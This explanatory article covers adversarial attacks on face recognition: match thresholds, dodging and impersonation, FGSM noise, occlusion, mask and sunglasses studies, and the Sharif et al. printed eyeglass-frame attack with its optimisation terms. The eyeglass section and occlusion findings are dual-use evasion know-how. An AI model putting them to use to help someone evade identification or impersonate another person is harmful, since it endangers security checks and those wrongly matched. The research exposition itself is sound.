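# Adversarial attacks that alter the face, and how they cause face recognition to misidentify people

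## How face recognition identifies a person and how it can be misled

Face recognition automatically compares face images to establish who a person is, or whether they are who they claim to be. Phones use it to unlock, border gates use it to check travellers against their passports, and police forces use it to look for a suspect among millions of booking photographs. Vakhshiteh, Nickabadi and Ramachandra (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition*, date the idea to the 1960s and the first successful system to the early 1990s. Accuracy then improved slowly for two decades, because methods described a face with only one or two layers of processing and dealt with lighting, pose, expression and covered features one at a time. Progress sped up with deep neural networks. In 2014 DeepFace, a nine-layer network trained on 4 million face images, rivalled human performance for the first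 time on photographs taken in uncontrolled conditions.

Someone who alters an image in the right way can make these networks return a wrong answer. Researchers call such a deliberate alteration an adversarial attack. Some attacks spread a faint computed pattern over the whole picture. Others change the face itself by covering part of it, moving its features, recolouring it or blending it with somebody else's. A person can wear some of these changes in front of a camera.

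### From photograph to match score

A face recogniser is any system that compares face images and reports whether they match or whom they match. It does not compare the images pixel by pixel, because photos of two strangers taken in the same booth can have more similar pixels than photos of one person taken on two different days.

The recogniser first finds the face in the picture. It then locates landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes and the outline of the jaw, and aligns the face by rotating and scaling the image until the eyes and mouth sit at standard positions. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) groups alignment with noise removal and pixel-value normalisation as pre-processing, the stage between the camera and the network.

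The aligned face then goes into the network, which turns it into an embedding, a list of typically a few hundred numbers. The embedding can be pictured as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. Developers train the network on many photographs of many people until the arrows for one person point in nearly the same direction and the arrows for different people point in different ones. Several well-known designs, including CosFace and ArcFace, build an explicit margin into the training to force a gap between one person's arrows and everybody else's. The network learns to use whatever combinations of pixels separate the people in the training set. These need not be the ones a human would look at, and no single number in the embedding stands for the width of the nose or the distance between the eyes.

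To compare two faces, the system measures how similar their embeddings are. The usual match score is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows *a* and *b*:

$$\text{score} = \cos\theta = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The score is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The system's operator chooses a threshold, and the system reports two images as showing the same person when their score reaches that threshold.

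### Four ways to use a score

Verification is a one-to-one check. At a passport gate, for example, the system compares the traveller's live face with the photograph in the passport's chip, then decides whether they match by checking a single score against a threshold.

Identification compares one face with a gallery of enrolled people. If the search uses a threshold, it returns everyone whose similarity score reaches that threshold, which may be nobody. An airport that compares passengers with a watchlist needs a threshold, because most passengers are not on the list and staff could not review a set of candidates for each of them.

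Police investigators mostly use a search with a threshold that is in effect zero. The system returns a list of candidates in order of score, and a human reviewer goes through it (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*). The list is full even if the person in the photograph is not in the gallery. This kind of search keeps correct matches that a threshold would discard. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2019) reported that for at least 5% of images, the search often ranked the right person first, but with a score too low to separate true matches from false ones.

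Older recognisers, and many of those used in attack experiments, are closed-set classifiers, which have one output for each enrolled person and pick the largest. If ten people are enrolled, the classifier identifies a stranger as one of the ten, unless its developers have set a minimum confidence below which they discard the answer. Vakhshiteh and colleagues define attacks as changes that switch the label a classifier assigns. Results in that form do not carry over directly to a system that compares embeddings.

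### False matches, false non-matches and the size of the gallery

A recogniser makes a false match when it judges two different people to be the same person, and a false non-match when it judges two images of one person to show different people. NIST counts a false match whenever the score for two different people is at or above the threshold. Raising the threshold therefore lowers the false match rate, the share of different-person comparisons that pass, but raises the false non-match rate, the share of same-person comparisons that fail. No threshold removes both errors as long as some pairs of images of different people score higher than some pairs of images of the same person.

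In a search the chance of a false match builds up with every comparison. Let *f* be the false match rate of a single comparison and *N* the number of people in the gallery. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that a search for someone who is not in the gallery still produces at least one false match is

$$P = 1 - (1 - f)^N$$

With *f* at one in a million and a gallery of 10,000 people, *P* is about 1%. With a million people, it is about 63%. With 12 million, it is nearly 100%, and the search produces an average of about twelve false matches. An error rate that seems negligible at a passport gate therefore makes a national search useless unless the operator raises the threshold substantially.

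Grother and colleagues worked backward from the false positive rate of a whole search to the false match rate of a single comparison. They searched a gallery of 12 million people with 331,201 photographs of people who were not in it, which amounts to almost 4 trillion comparisons. To keep false positives to 1 search in 400, an algorithm could produce only about 828 false positives, or about one in every 5 billion comparisons. They add that this last figure has a strict meaning only for algorithms that search through a series of one-to-one comparisons, which not all do.

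Independence is also a simplification. Relatives look alike, and a search for a person whose twin is in the gallery may return the twin every time, however small *f* is on average. Lookalikes cause the same problem to a lesser degree. This is why strict thresholds cause so many missed matches in practice. When Grother and colleagues required that only one in a thousand searches for people not in the gallery return anyone, the two most accurate algorithms of 2021 missed between 3% and 5% of the people who were in it, and the other leading algorithms in the comparison missed more than 8%. Poor images and ageing had lowered the scores of some genuine pairs so far that they began to overlap with the very high scores of twins, lookalikes and people enrolled twice under different identities.

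### How accurate current recognisers are

NIST runs a continuing evaluation to which developers submit their algorithms, and keeps its test photographs to itself so that nobody can train on them. *Biometric Update*, a trade publication, has summarised the one-to-one results of 6 October and 6 November 2026 in Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 face verification results reveal wide accuracy gaps across applications*. The best result differs a great deal with the kind of photograph:

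| Photographs compared | False match rate set by NIST | Lowest false non-match rate |
|---|---|---|
| Booking photo with booking photo | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% |
| Visa photo with border photo | 1 in a million | 0.14% |
| Border photo with border photo | 1 in a million | 0.28% |
| Kiosk photo with border photo | 1 in a million | 3.72% |

People may not face the camera at self-service kiosks, and the light varies. Even the best algorithm for kiosk photographs rejects about one genuine traveller in 27, compared with one in 700 for visa photographs. No single algorithm leads in all four rows. The developer SenseTime has the lowest rejection rate on kiosk photographs but ranks behind two others on visa photographs.

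Many algorithms also make more errors than the leaders. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that a newcomer ranked 112th among more than 350 algorithms on border photographs failed to match 1.08% of genuine pairs, roughly four times the lowest rate in the table. A buyer who reads only the headline figures may be using a much weaker algorithm than those figures suggest.

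Biometric Update's *Idemia PS face biometrics score high accuracy at scale in latest NIST* reports the best current result for searches of a gallery of 12 million people. At a rate of one false positive per thousand searches, an algorithm from the French company Idemia missed 1.11% of the enrolled people, compared with 3% to 5% for the best algorithms of 2021. It missed 7.50% on side-view photographs, which NIST tests separately.

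These tests use booking, visa, border and kiosk photographs. They measure how often a recogniser fails because of ordinary variation, such as bad light, a turned head or ten years of ageing, but not how well it resists someone trying to fool it.

### Dodging and impersonation

An attacker may try to avoid being recognised as themselves, which is called dodging, or to be recognised as a specific other person, which is called impersonation. Dodging is usually easier than impersonation.

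Suppose the threshold is a cosine of 0.4, so two embeddings match if they are within about 66 degrees of each other. The embedding of a new photograph of the attacker is 50 degrees from that of the attacker's stored photograph (score 0.64), so the system recognises the attacker. A stranger's embedding is 90 degrees from that of the new photograph (score 0). The attacker has to move the new embedding at least 16 degrees further from the stored one to dodge recognition, or about 24 degrees closer to the stranger's to impersonate the stranger.

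The direction of a push matters more than the difference between 16 and 24. In a space of several hundred dimensions, a great many directions lead away from one's own stored photograph, but only a narrow range leads towards one particular stranger. A push in an arbitrary direction is almost exactly at right angles to both. The geometry implies that such a push still dodges recognition once it reaches about 52 degrees, because any large enough disturbance spoils the resemblance. It never impersonates the stranger, because the angle to the stranger stays at 90 degrees however hard the attacker pushes. A crude disguise can therefore be enough for dodging, while impersonation generally requires either some knowledge of the target's embedding or a copied part of the target's face.

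Raising the threshold makes impersonation harder but dodging easier. At 0.5 (60 degrees), dodging needs a shift of only 10 degrees, while impersonation needs 30. A poor photograph also makes dodging easier. If bad light has already put the attacker's image 60 degrees from the stored one, 6 more degrees are enough under the original threshold.

The result of a successful dodge depends on the system. Published descriptions of dodging are inconsistent, and each fits a different system. Vakhshiteh and colleagues define dodging as having a face misidentified as an arbitrary other face. Wang and colleagues describe it in one place as an attack after which the system recognises no identity, and in another as one that yields any identity except the correct one.

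A successful dodge makes a verification system return "no match", which is little help to someone trying to get through a gate but can help someone seeking a second passport under a new name. A search with a threshold usually returns nothing, though it may return a wrong person whose score passes the threshold. A closed-set classifier always returns a wrong name because it has no option to return none. A ranked search still returns a list of candidates. If the dodge has pushed the right person off that list, everyone left on it is innocent, and the top candidates are there because they look like the person in the altered photograph. The attacker did not choose them and may not know they exist. A reviewer who assumes the first candidate is the culprit will then accuse the wrong person, and false matches have led to wrongful arrests even without an attack.

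### What the attacker knows, and where the change is made

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the recogniser's full architecture and learned parameters, and can use them to calculate exactly how each pixel affects the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and observe the results, or may not even be able to do that. Commercial recognisers are black boxes to almost everyone outside the companies that develop them.

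Black-box attackers, who do not know the target recogniser's internals, commonly compute the attack on a recogniser whose internals they do know and hope that it also works on the target. Researchers call this transfer. It happens because networks trained for the same task tend to rely on similar features of the face, but it is far from reliable. Vakhshiteh and colleagues rank transfer between two networks of the same architecture with different training data as easier than transfer between different architectures. A success rate from a white-box experiment therefore gives little idea of the danger to a system in use. The success rate on a recogniser that was not used to design the attack is more informative.

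Attacks also differ in when the change is made. Digital attacks alter the image file after the camera has taken the picture, so the attacker needs a way to submit a file, such as a photo upload. Physical attacks alter what is in front of the camera, for instance with a sticker, a hat or eyeglass frames, and the attacker can't control individual pixels. Wang and colleagues point out that printers and cameras distort fine patterns, and that people can change their own face but not the background, which rules out most attacks that depend on the whole image. They found 40 papers on physical attacks against face recognition from 2016 to 2024 and call research in the area relatively scarce.

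### Random noise, adversarial noise and changes to the face

People often use the word "noise" for three quite different things.

Random noise consists of pixel changes made by chance, such as the grain in a photograph taken at night. Adversarial noise also consists of small changes to pixels all over the image and can look much like grain, but someone has computed it to mislead a recogniser. A face-region attack covers, moves, recolours or replaces particular parts of the face, and the change is visible, although it may not look suspicious.

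The simplest recipe for adversarial noise is the fast gradient sign method, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014. Vakhshiteh and colleagues give it as

$$n = \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, l)\right), \qquad x' = x + n$$

Here *x* is the original image, *l* its correct label and *θ* the parameters of the network. The cost *J* grows as the network's output moves away from the correct label. The gradient ∇ₓ*J* lists how fast the cost would rise if each pixel value in the image rose a little. The sign function keeps only the plus or minus of each entry. In a single step, the attack then moves every pixel value up or down by the same small amount *ε*, in whichever direction raises the cost. The same method works against a recogniser that compares embeddings, with the match score in place of the label. The noise then lowers the score with one's own stored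 photograph or raises the score with somebody else's.

A change too faint to see can turn an embedding by tens of degrees because an image contains a very large number of pixel values and the attacker changes all of them in a coordinated way. An image of 112 by 112 pixels with three colour values each has 37,632 values, each on a scale from 0 to 255. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that changing any single value by one level, which nobody would notice, shifts the match score by 0.00001. If every value changes by one level and all the shifts point the same way, they add up to about 0.38. That is more than the drop of 0.24 needed to dodge in the earlier example, where the attacker's own photograph scored 0.64 against a threshold of 0.4.

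If every value instead changes by one level in a random direction, about half the shifts raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. The net effect typically grows with the square root of the number of values, which is about 194 for 37,632 values, and the score moves by roughly 0.002. The computed change is exactly the same size but moves the score about 194 times as far, and this gap widens as images get larger. In real networks, some pixels have more influence than others, and the effects add up this simply only when the changes are small. Still, the comparison shows why robustness to random noise is very weak evidence of robustness to adversarial noise.

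Face-region attacks work on another principle. Wang and colleagues write a physical attack as

$$x' = (1 - M)\cdot x + M \cdot p$$

where *M* is a mask, equal to 1 inside the chosen region and 0 everywhere else, and *p* is whatever the attacker puts there. Outside the region the image stays as it was. Inside it the original pixels are gone, and the formula sets no limit on how different the new ones may be. Adversarial noise makes a tiny change everywhere, and this makes a large change in one place. The formula fits a sticker or a pair of glasses well, and a shifted mouth or a face blended from two people less well, since those changes move or mix the original pixels instead of overwriting them.

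In the formula, *p* can be a plain scarf as well as a pattern optimised against a particular recogniser, so it need not be computed. An attacker can use a scarf without knowing the recogniser's internals. The scarf removes some of the information that the network would have used to tell one person from another. How much this impairs recognition depends on which part of the face the scarf hides.

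## Covered facial features compared with random noise

Goswami, Ratha and colleagues (2018) compared covered features with random noise in *Unravelling Robustness of Deep Learning based Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks*. They altered the same photographs in both ways and ran them through the same five recognisers.

### Five ways to spoil a photograph

Goswami and colleagues made two of the five changes without regard to where the face was. In one, they drew black lines, one pixel wide, from edge to edge of the picture, forming a rough grid. In the other, they added random noise by picking pixels at random and flipping one of the three highest of the eight binary digits that store a pixel's value, which ranges from 0 to 255. Flipping the highest digit changes the value by 128, the next by 64 and the third by 32, which is enough to ruin a match score if enough pixels are changed.

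The other three changes, positioned using automatically detected facial landmarks, were a black band across the picture at eye height, a mask over the forehead and brows, and a beard-like mask over the lower face. None of the five changes was optimised against a recogniser. Attackers who compute a pattern, as with printed eyeglass frames, can have a greater effect while altering a smaller area, and can try to impersonate a chosen person.

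Four of the five recognisers were neural networks. OpenFace is an open-source version of FaceNet, VGG-Face is a deeper network, and LightCNN has only five convolutional layers. L-CSSE is an autoencoder, a network that learns by reconstructing its input, and its training also used identity labels. The fifth recogniser was an unnamed commercial matcher that did not use deep learning.

The photographs came from two public collections. The Multiple Encounters Dataset (MEDS) supplied 858 frontal images of 518 people, and the Point and Shoot Challenge (PaSC) supplied 4,688 images of 293 people, generally of lower quality. For each change, Goswami and colleagues altered a random half of the images and repeated the comparison.

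The table gives the genuine accept rate they measured at 1% false accepts. This rate is the percentage of same-person pairs accepted at a threshold that also accepts 1% of different-person pairs.

| Recogniser and photo set | Unaltered | Grid lines | Bit noise | Forehead and brow | Eyes | Beard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial, MEDS | 24.1 | 20.9 | 14.5 | 19.0 | 0.0 | 24.8 |
| OpenFace, MEDS | 66.7 | 49.5 | 43.8 | 47.9 | 16.4 | 48.2 |
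| VGG-Face, MEDS | 78.4 | 50.3 | 45.0 | 25.7 | 10.9 | 47.7 |
| LightCNN, MEDS | 89.3 | 80.1 | 71.5 | 62.8 | 26.7 | 70.7 |
| L-CSSE, MEDS | 89.1 | 81.9 | 83.4 | 55.8 | 27.3 | 70.5 |
| Commercial, PaSC | 40.3 | 24.3 | 19.1 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| OpenFace, PaSC | 39.4 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 14.9 | 6.5 | 22.6 |
| VGG-Face, PaSC | 54.3 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 15.2 | 8.8 | 24.0 |
| LightCNN, PaSC | 60.1 | 24.6 | 29.5 | 31.9 | 24.4 | 38.1 |
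| L-CSSE, PaSC | 61.2 | 43.1 | 36.9 | 29.4 | 39.1 | 39.8 |

### Covered eyes against bit noise

On MEDS, covering the eyes lowered every recogniser's score more than any other alteration did. VGG-Face fell from 78.4% to 45.0% with bit noise and to 10.9% with the eyes covered. Noise barely affected L-CSSE's score, but covering the eyes reduced it to below 30%.

The pattern did not hold on PaSC, where VGG-Face fell from 54.3% to 1.3% with noise and 3.2% with grid lines, compared with 8.8% with the eyes covered. L-CSSE fell most when the forehead and brows were covered. The beard did less harm than the noise to all four networks. The experiment supports the conclusion that the eye region mattered a great deal to these recognisers, and that on the better photographs it mattered most. It doesn't support a general rule that changes to facial regions do more harm than changes that ignore the face.

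The number of flipped pixels, the density of the grid and the height of the eye band are all free choices, and Goswami and colleagues give no common scale for comparing their strength. The ranking could therefore change with more noise or a narrower band.

A fairer test covers the same small amount of the picture in different places. Borsukiewicz, Klein and Samhi (2025), in *Explainable AI for Analyzing Person-Specific Patterns in Facial Recognition Tasks*, did this with nine recognisers, including ArcFace and CosFace networks. They first traced which pixels contributed most to the match between two photographs of one person. Covering the most relevant 1% of pixels lowered the match score by 0.115 on average, about four times the drop of 0.029 from covering random positions. The positions found using one recogniser also worked on others. A drop of 0.115 is still modest, since a pair that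 scores 0.64 would still match at a threshold of 0.4.

The nose was the most important area in that analysis, with between 19% and 30% of the critical pixels, depending on the recogniser. A band across the whole face at eye height also covers the bridge of the nose, so the finding about the nose is consistent with the result for covered eyes. The critical areas differed from person to person, so a covering that works well on one face may work less well on another.

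Goswami and colleagues also conclude that the distortions affect deep networks more than the commercial matcher. This is often true in percentage points, but the commercial matcher accepted only 24.1% of genuine MEDS pairs without distortion, so its rate could not fall far. Bit noise reduced the number of genuine pairs it accepted by 40%, compared with 20% for LightCNN and 6% for L-CSSE. When the eyes were covered, it accepted none.

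They also compared their crude changes with two kinds of adversarial noise: DeepFool, which computes a very small change for each image, and universal perturbations, which add one computed pattern to every image. On PaSC, the crude changes lowered VGG-Face's accuracy about as much as the computed noise did. On MEDS, the computed noise had very little effect. The computed noise is nearly invisible, though, while a black bar across the face is easy to see. The crude changes can also prevent the software from detecting a face at all, and a standard face detector of the time found only about 60% of the altered faces. At a passport gate, an undetected face leads to another attempt or a check by an officer, but someone walking past a surveillance camera avoids being identified.

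### What a falling accept rate measures

All these numbers describe failures to match people to themselves, which in attack terms is dodging. None of the five changes moved a face towards a match with any particular other person, and VGG-Face's fall from 78.4% to 10.9% does not mean that it mistook two thirds of the people for somebody else.

VGG-Face accepted 54.3% of genuine PaSC pairs before the noise, and 1.3% after a random half of the images were altered. The second figure is lower than it should be if the threshold stayed the same. About a quarter of all pairs contain no altered image, and at the same threshold VGG-Face would still accept 54.3% of those. It would therefore accept nearly 14% of all genuine pairs even if it rejected every pair with an altered image.

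The threshold must therefore have risen, because the measure adjusts it to keep the false accept rate at 1%. If adding the same kind of noise to photographs of two strangers makes the network score them as more similar, the threshold rises and unaltered genuine pairs fall below it. The same explanation applies to VGG-Face on MEDS with the eyes covered, where the genuine accept rate was 10.9%, although the unaltered pairs alone should have kept it near 20%.

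This is an inference from the published rates, but it affects how to interpret them. A deployed system normally keeps its threshold fixed, so the same resemblance between altered images of different people would cause false matches, which the genuine accept rate does not measure.

### Masks

Face recognisers had already improved greatly when the pandemic gave developers a strong reason to deal with covered faces, and they have kept improving since. *NIST Symposium*, by Grother, Ngan and Watson, gives the example of the US developer Rank One Computing. At one false match per million, its algorithms rejected 28% of genuine pairs in 2017 and under 0.2% in 2023. Goswami and colleagues allowed one false accept per hundred, which is ten thousand times more lenient, and VGG-Face still rejected 22% of unaltered MEDS pairs. Their percentages are now mainly of historical interest.

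Masks reduced the accuracy of pre-pandemic algorithms by very different amounts. In slides from October, NIST (2020) compared two algorithms that had similar miss rates on bare faces. With masks, one algorithm's miss rate rose from 0.4% to 2.4%, while the other's rose from 1% to 43%.

Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B*, tested 65 newer algorithms and compiled results for 152 in all. They digitally added masks to border photographs and compared these with unmasked photographs from visa and other immigration applications. With one false match allowed per 100,000 comparisons, the best algorithms failed to match about 0.3% of travellers without masks and about 5% with the largest mask, which covered around 70% of the face. The best algorithms of mid-2017 had roughly the same 5% error rate on uncovered faces. Other algorithms that did well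 on uncovered faces failed to match 10% to 40% of masked ones.

The miss rate rose sharply as masks covered more of the nose. For the median newer algorithm, a mask worn below the nose multiplied the miss rate by about 6, a mask in the usual position by about 20, and one reaching nearly to the eyes by about 30. Black and red masks caused more errors than white and light-blue ones in many algorithms, but Ngan and colleagues could not explain why.

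They also measured false matches at a fixed threshold. When only one of the two photographs showed a mask, false matches usually became slightly rarer. When both did, most algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches as without masks, which would raise a rate of 1 in 100,000 to between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. This is probably because the masks make two strangers look more alike and hide features that would tell them apart. An airport that photographs masked passengers at check-in and again at boarding would have this problem.

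Algorithms from two developers, Idemia and Pensees, kept nearly the same false match rate in every combination of masked and unmasked photographs. Ngan and colleagues suggest that one way to build such a system is to detect masks and compare only the region around the eyes whenever either photograph has one.

Accuracy has since improved further. Neurotechnology's *FRTE Face Masks Effects*, a developer's summary of NIST's results as of December 2023, reports a lowest miss rate of 0.60% with masks and 0.13% without, at one false match per million. Masks still raise the lowest miss rate more than fourfold, but the best algorithms now rarely fail to recognise a cooperative person facing the camera with a covered mouth and nose, at least when the mask is drawn by software.

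### Sunglasses and poor photographs

A mask leaves the eyes visible, and Ngan and colleagues did not test covered eyes. The nearest modern counterpart to the eye band is *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy*, by Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024). They used an app to add dark sunglasses to 15,088 good frontal photographs and searched galleries of 575 white women and 575 white men with two recognisers, ArcFace and AdaFace. Each person's newest photograph was the search image, and the older ones formed the gallery.

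For each search, Tian and colleagues subtracted the best score of anyone else from the best score of the right person. Sunglasses reduced this difference by about 0.19 on the cosine scale, as much as strong blur or shrinking the picture to 37 by 37 pixels. Most of the reduction came from people matching their own photographs less well, while other people's scores changed little.

On clean photographs the right person usually had enough of a lead to absorb the loss. Sunglasses alone put a wrong person first in 0.5% of AdaFace's searches for women, or 3 out of 575, and in none of the other cases. Sunglasses and blur together cost a lead of about 0.37, and the errors rose much faster than that:

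| Search image | AdaFace, women | AdaFace, men | ArcFace, women | ArcFace, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sunglasses | 0.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Blur | 0.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sunglasses and blur | 4.5% | 1.6% | 3.7% | 0.9% |
| Sunglasses and low resolution | 3.3% | 0.9% | 3.7% | 0.7% |

Here a failure to match oneself does turn into a match with someone else, although nobody in these photographs was impersonating anyone.

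The percentages would be higher in a police gallery of millions. However, slides by Grother and colleagues show a search of a gallery of 12 million in which a photograph of a man in sunglasses returned the right person first, with a high score. A search with another photograph did not return the right person among the first 50 candidates, even though that person was in the gallery. These examples were hand-picked, so they show that such results are possible but not how often they occur.

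Tests with digitally added coverings probably understate how hard it is to recognise covered faces. Tian and colleagues compared digital sunglasses with real ones on an older photo collection and found that the real ones lowered the scores more, perhaps because of reflections in the lenses. *MoDE* (2025), which proposes a recogniser for covered faces, also found real coverings harder than artificial ones, in tests that included 352 photographs of 44 masked volunteers in public places. Mainstream recognisers still lost accuracy in its tests, which it attributes to a shortage of covered faces in the training data.

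Tian and colleagues tested that explanation by training a series of recognisers on 500,000 images each, raising the share that showed sunglasses from zero to 23%. Fewer than 4% of the images in WebFace4M, a widely used training collection, show dark sunglasses. In searches for women wearing sunglasses, the top match was wrong 43% less often, and 57% less often when the added images came from a generative model. The recognisers identified every man correctly in both cases. Accuracy on ordinary test photographs stayed at about 95% throughout.

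## Printed eyeglass frames

Sunglasses and blur can cause a match with the wrong person, but the wearer can't choose who that is. A pattern computed for a particular recogniser can make that choice possible. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, printed such patterns, fixed them to the front of eyeglasses and wore them in front of a camera. In some tests, the recogniser identified the wearer as a celebrity they had picked at random. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey of ways to hide a face from recognisers, still treats these frames as the foundation for physical attacks on face recognition.

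Sharif and colleagues wanted an attack that works through a camera without bystanders noticing. Heavy makeup or a mask can also mislead a recogniser, but would probably make a guard suspicious. Many people wear glasses, and a wearer whom the system fails to recognise can plausibly blame the system.

### From the whole face to the frames

Sharif and colleagues first attacked image files, using VGG-Face as a closed-set classifier for 2,622 celebrities. They used three photographs of each of 20 of these celebrities and let the attack change any pixel of the face. Every attempt succeeded, both at dodging and at impersonating a randomly chosen celebrity. The average change was only 1.7 levels on the scale from 0 to 255, which people are unlikely to see.

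To use such a pattern in front of a camera, an attacker would have to print or paint it. Sharif and colleagues printed patterns and scanned them to measure how much the colours changed. The scanned colours differed from the originals by 22.9 levels on average, about 13 times the change that the attack relied on.

Errors in random directions largely cancel, so they would not necessarily ruin the attack by themselves. The more likely problem is that printers and cameras lose differences of one or two levels, so neighbouring shades come out the same and the coordinated pattern never reaches the recogniser. Sharif and colleagues inferred this failure from the size of the error and did not test a printed whole-face pattern. Faint patterns do sometimes survive printing. *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, the follow-up paper by Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2019),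 cites an experiment by Kurakin and colleagues in which faint noise covering an entire picture still misled a network after printing. But that picture was on paper, and nobody can recolour a living face so precisely.

They therefore restricted the attack to the frames, which cover about 6.5% of the image, or some 3,300 of 50,000 pixels. With fewer pixels available, each one has to change more. If the effects of single pixels simply added up, each would have to change about 15 times as much to produce the same total effect, or roughly 26 levels instead of 1.7. That change would look very odd on skin, but on glasses it looks like a colourful pattern. Because the frames can have any colour, the attack can also change pixels by much more than 26 levels.

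Sharif and colleagues tested the frames on image files with VGG-Face and two smaller classifiers built from it, one for 10 people and one for 143. Every dodging attempt succeeded against all three. Every impersonation attempt succeeded against the two smaller classifiers, and impersonation succeeded for 55 of 60 photographs (91.67%) against VGG-Face. Sharif and colleagues suspect that when thousands of people are enrolled, some of them lie between the attacker and the target, so an image pushed towards the target can be identified as one of them instead.

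### What the pattern has to achieve

For the physical attack, they looked for the frame colours *r* that make this sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_{x \in X} L(x + r,\, t) \;+\; \kappa_1\, TV(r) \;+\; \kappa_2\, NPS(r)$$

*X* is a set of photographs of the wearer, *t* is the target, and the constants κ₁ and κ₂ weight the second and third terms.

*L* is the classification loss, which is essentially the negative logarithm of the probability that the recogniser gives to the target. It is about 4.6 when that probability is 1%, 0.7 when it is 50%, and 0.01 when it is 99%. Lowering the loss makes the recogniser more confident that it sees the target. The attack is white-box. Sharif and colleagues took many small steps and recalculated the direction each time, whereas the fast gradient sign method takes a single step. For dodging, they instead raised the loss for the wearer's own name.

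The sum covers several photographs because a pattern computed for one may depend on details missing from others, such as a slight tilt of the head. A single pattern that lowers the loss in dozens of photographs is more likely to work in new ones. For the same reason, they allowed for small shifts in the position of the glasses.

*TV* stands for total variation, which adds up the colour differences between neighbouring pixels. Frames in a single colour score zero, and a fine black-and-white checkerboard scores very high. Cameras blur sharp jumps between tiny dots, so an attack that relied on them would lose its effect. Smooth patches of colour also look more natural. *Powerful Physical Adversarial Examples Against Practical Face Recognition Systems* (2022) reports that a different smoothness term, which takes effect later in the computation, raised the average success of physical attacks by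 17% in white-box tests and nearly doubled it in black-box tests.

*NPS*, the non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer cannot produce. For each pixel, it multiplies together the distances between the pixel's colour and every colour in a set of printable colours, so the product is zero if the pixel matches any of them. Without this penalty, the computation could produce a vivid colour that the printer would replace with a duller one, which might change the recogniser's output considerably.

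These aims conflict. Plain brown frames would do very well on smoothness and printability but would hardly make anyone look like the target. The result is a compromise that is less successful than an attack on an image file could be.

The colours on the frames come from the recogniser's own calculations, and they need not look like the target to a human. The formula has no term that compares the frames with a picture of the target, and it doesn't require the pattern to resemble commercial eyeglass frames. Schneier on Security's *Fooling Facial Recognition Systems* (2016) mistakenly described the glasses as printed with elements of other people's faces.

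### Three wearers and two recognisers

The first three authors, Mahmood Sharif, Sruti Bhagavatula and Lujo Bauer, wore the glasses. They had enrolled themselves in two classifiers, one for 10 people and one for 143, because a closed-set classifier misidentifies anyone not enrolled, even without an attack. The other people enrolled were celebrities and, in the smaller classifier, two more members of the laboratory. Without the printed glasses, both classifiers recognised all three authors in every photograph.

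The wearers stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without outside windows. They kept a neutral expression and moved their heads slightly while the camera took 30 to 50 photographs for each attack. Printing a pair cost about 22 cents. The table gives the share of photographs in which each attack succeeded:

| Recogniser | Wearer | Dodging | Impersonation target | Impersonation | Impersonation with threshold |
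|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | Bauer | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| 10 people | Bhagavatula | 97.22% | Sharif | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| 10 people | Sharif | 80.00% | Clive Owen | 16.13% | 0% |
| 143 people | Bauer | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | Bhagavatula | 100% | Colin Powell | 16.22% | 0% |
| 143 people | Sharif | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

Dodging worked nearly every time, except that Sharif at first failed against the smaller recogniser in every photograph. He was the only person in its training data who wore glasses, and the researchers suspect that it had learned to associate glasses with him. He needed larger frames, covering 10% of the image, to succeed in 80% of photographs. He also wore the larger frames when he tried to be recognised as Clive Owen.

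Impersonation succeeded in 68% of photographs on average, compared with 100% for the attacks on image files against the same two recognisers. Four of the six attempts succeeded in at least 87% of photographs, and the other two in about one in six. The difference seems to depend on the pairing of wearer and target. The size of the gallery doesn't explain it, because each recogniser produced one of the two poor results. Six pairings are too few to show what makes a pairing easy, but the wearer and target clearly don't have to look alike, since Bauer, a 41-year-old man, passed as the actress Milla Jovovich in most of his photographs.

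These percentages are shares of photographs. The 87.87% is consistent with 29 of 33 photographs of one man on one occasion, so it doesn't mean that 88% of men could pass as Jovovich.

### What a threshold leaves

The larger recogniser misidentified Bhagavatula as Colin Powell in 16.22% of photographs, although it gave Powell an average probability of only 8%. Requiring a minimum probability rules out such weak matches. Sharif and colleagues set it at 85% for the smaller recogniser and 90% for the larger one.

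With these thresholds, the average impersonation success rate fell from 68% to 54%. Both weak impersonations now failed every time. Bauer's success rate as Jovovich fell from 87.87% to 48.48%, because the recogniser often ranked Jovovich first but with a score below the threshold. The impersonations of Malkovich and Daly still succeeded 100% of the time.

The threshold changes how much an attacker gains from repeated attempts. Sharif and colleagues point out that success in one of six photographs may be enough to get through a door that allows unlimited attempts. But with the threshold, neither of these two attacks worked in any photograph, so trying again would probably not have helped. Someone who succeeds in about half the photographs, as Bauer did, needs only a few attempts.

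In tests without an attack, the smaller recogniser made no false matches at its chosen threshold and accepted 92.31% of genuine photographs. The larger recogniser had a false match rate of about 0.4%, or 1 in 250. That is lax next to NIST's one in a million for border photographs, although the two rates are not strictly comparable. When Sharif and colleagues raised the threshold far enough to eliminate false matches, the larger recogniser accepted only 41.42% of genuine photographs. The two perfect impersonations therefore succeeded against a recogniser whose operator could not have eliminated false matches without rejecting most genuine photographs. Modern recognisers distinguish people much better, so they can use a high threshold with fewer wrong rejections.

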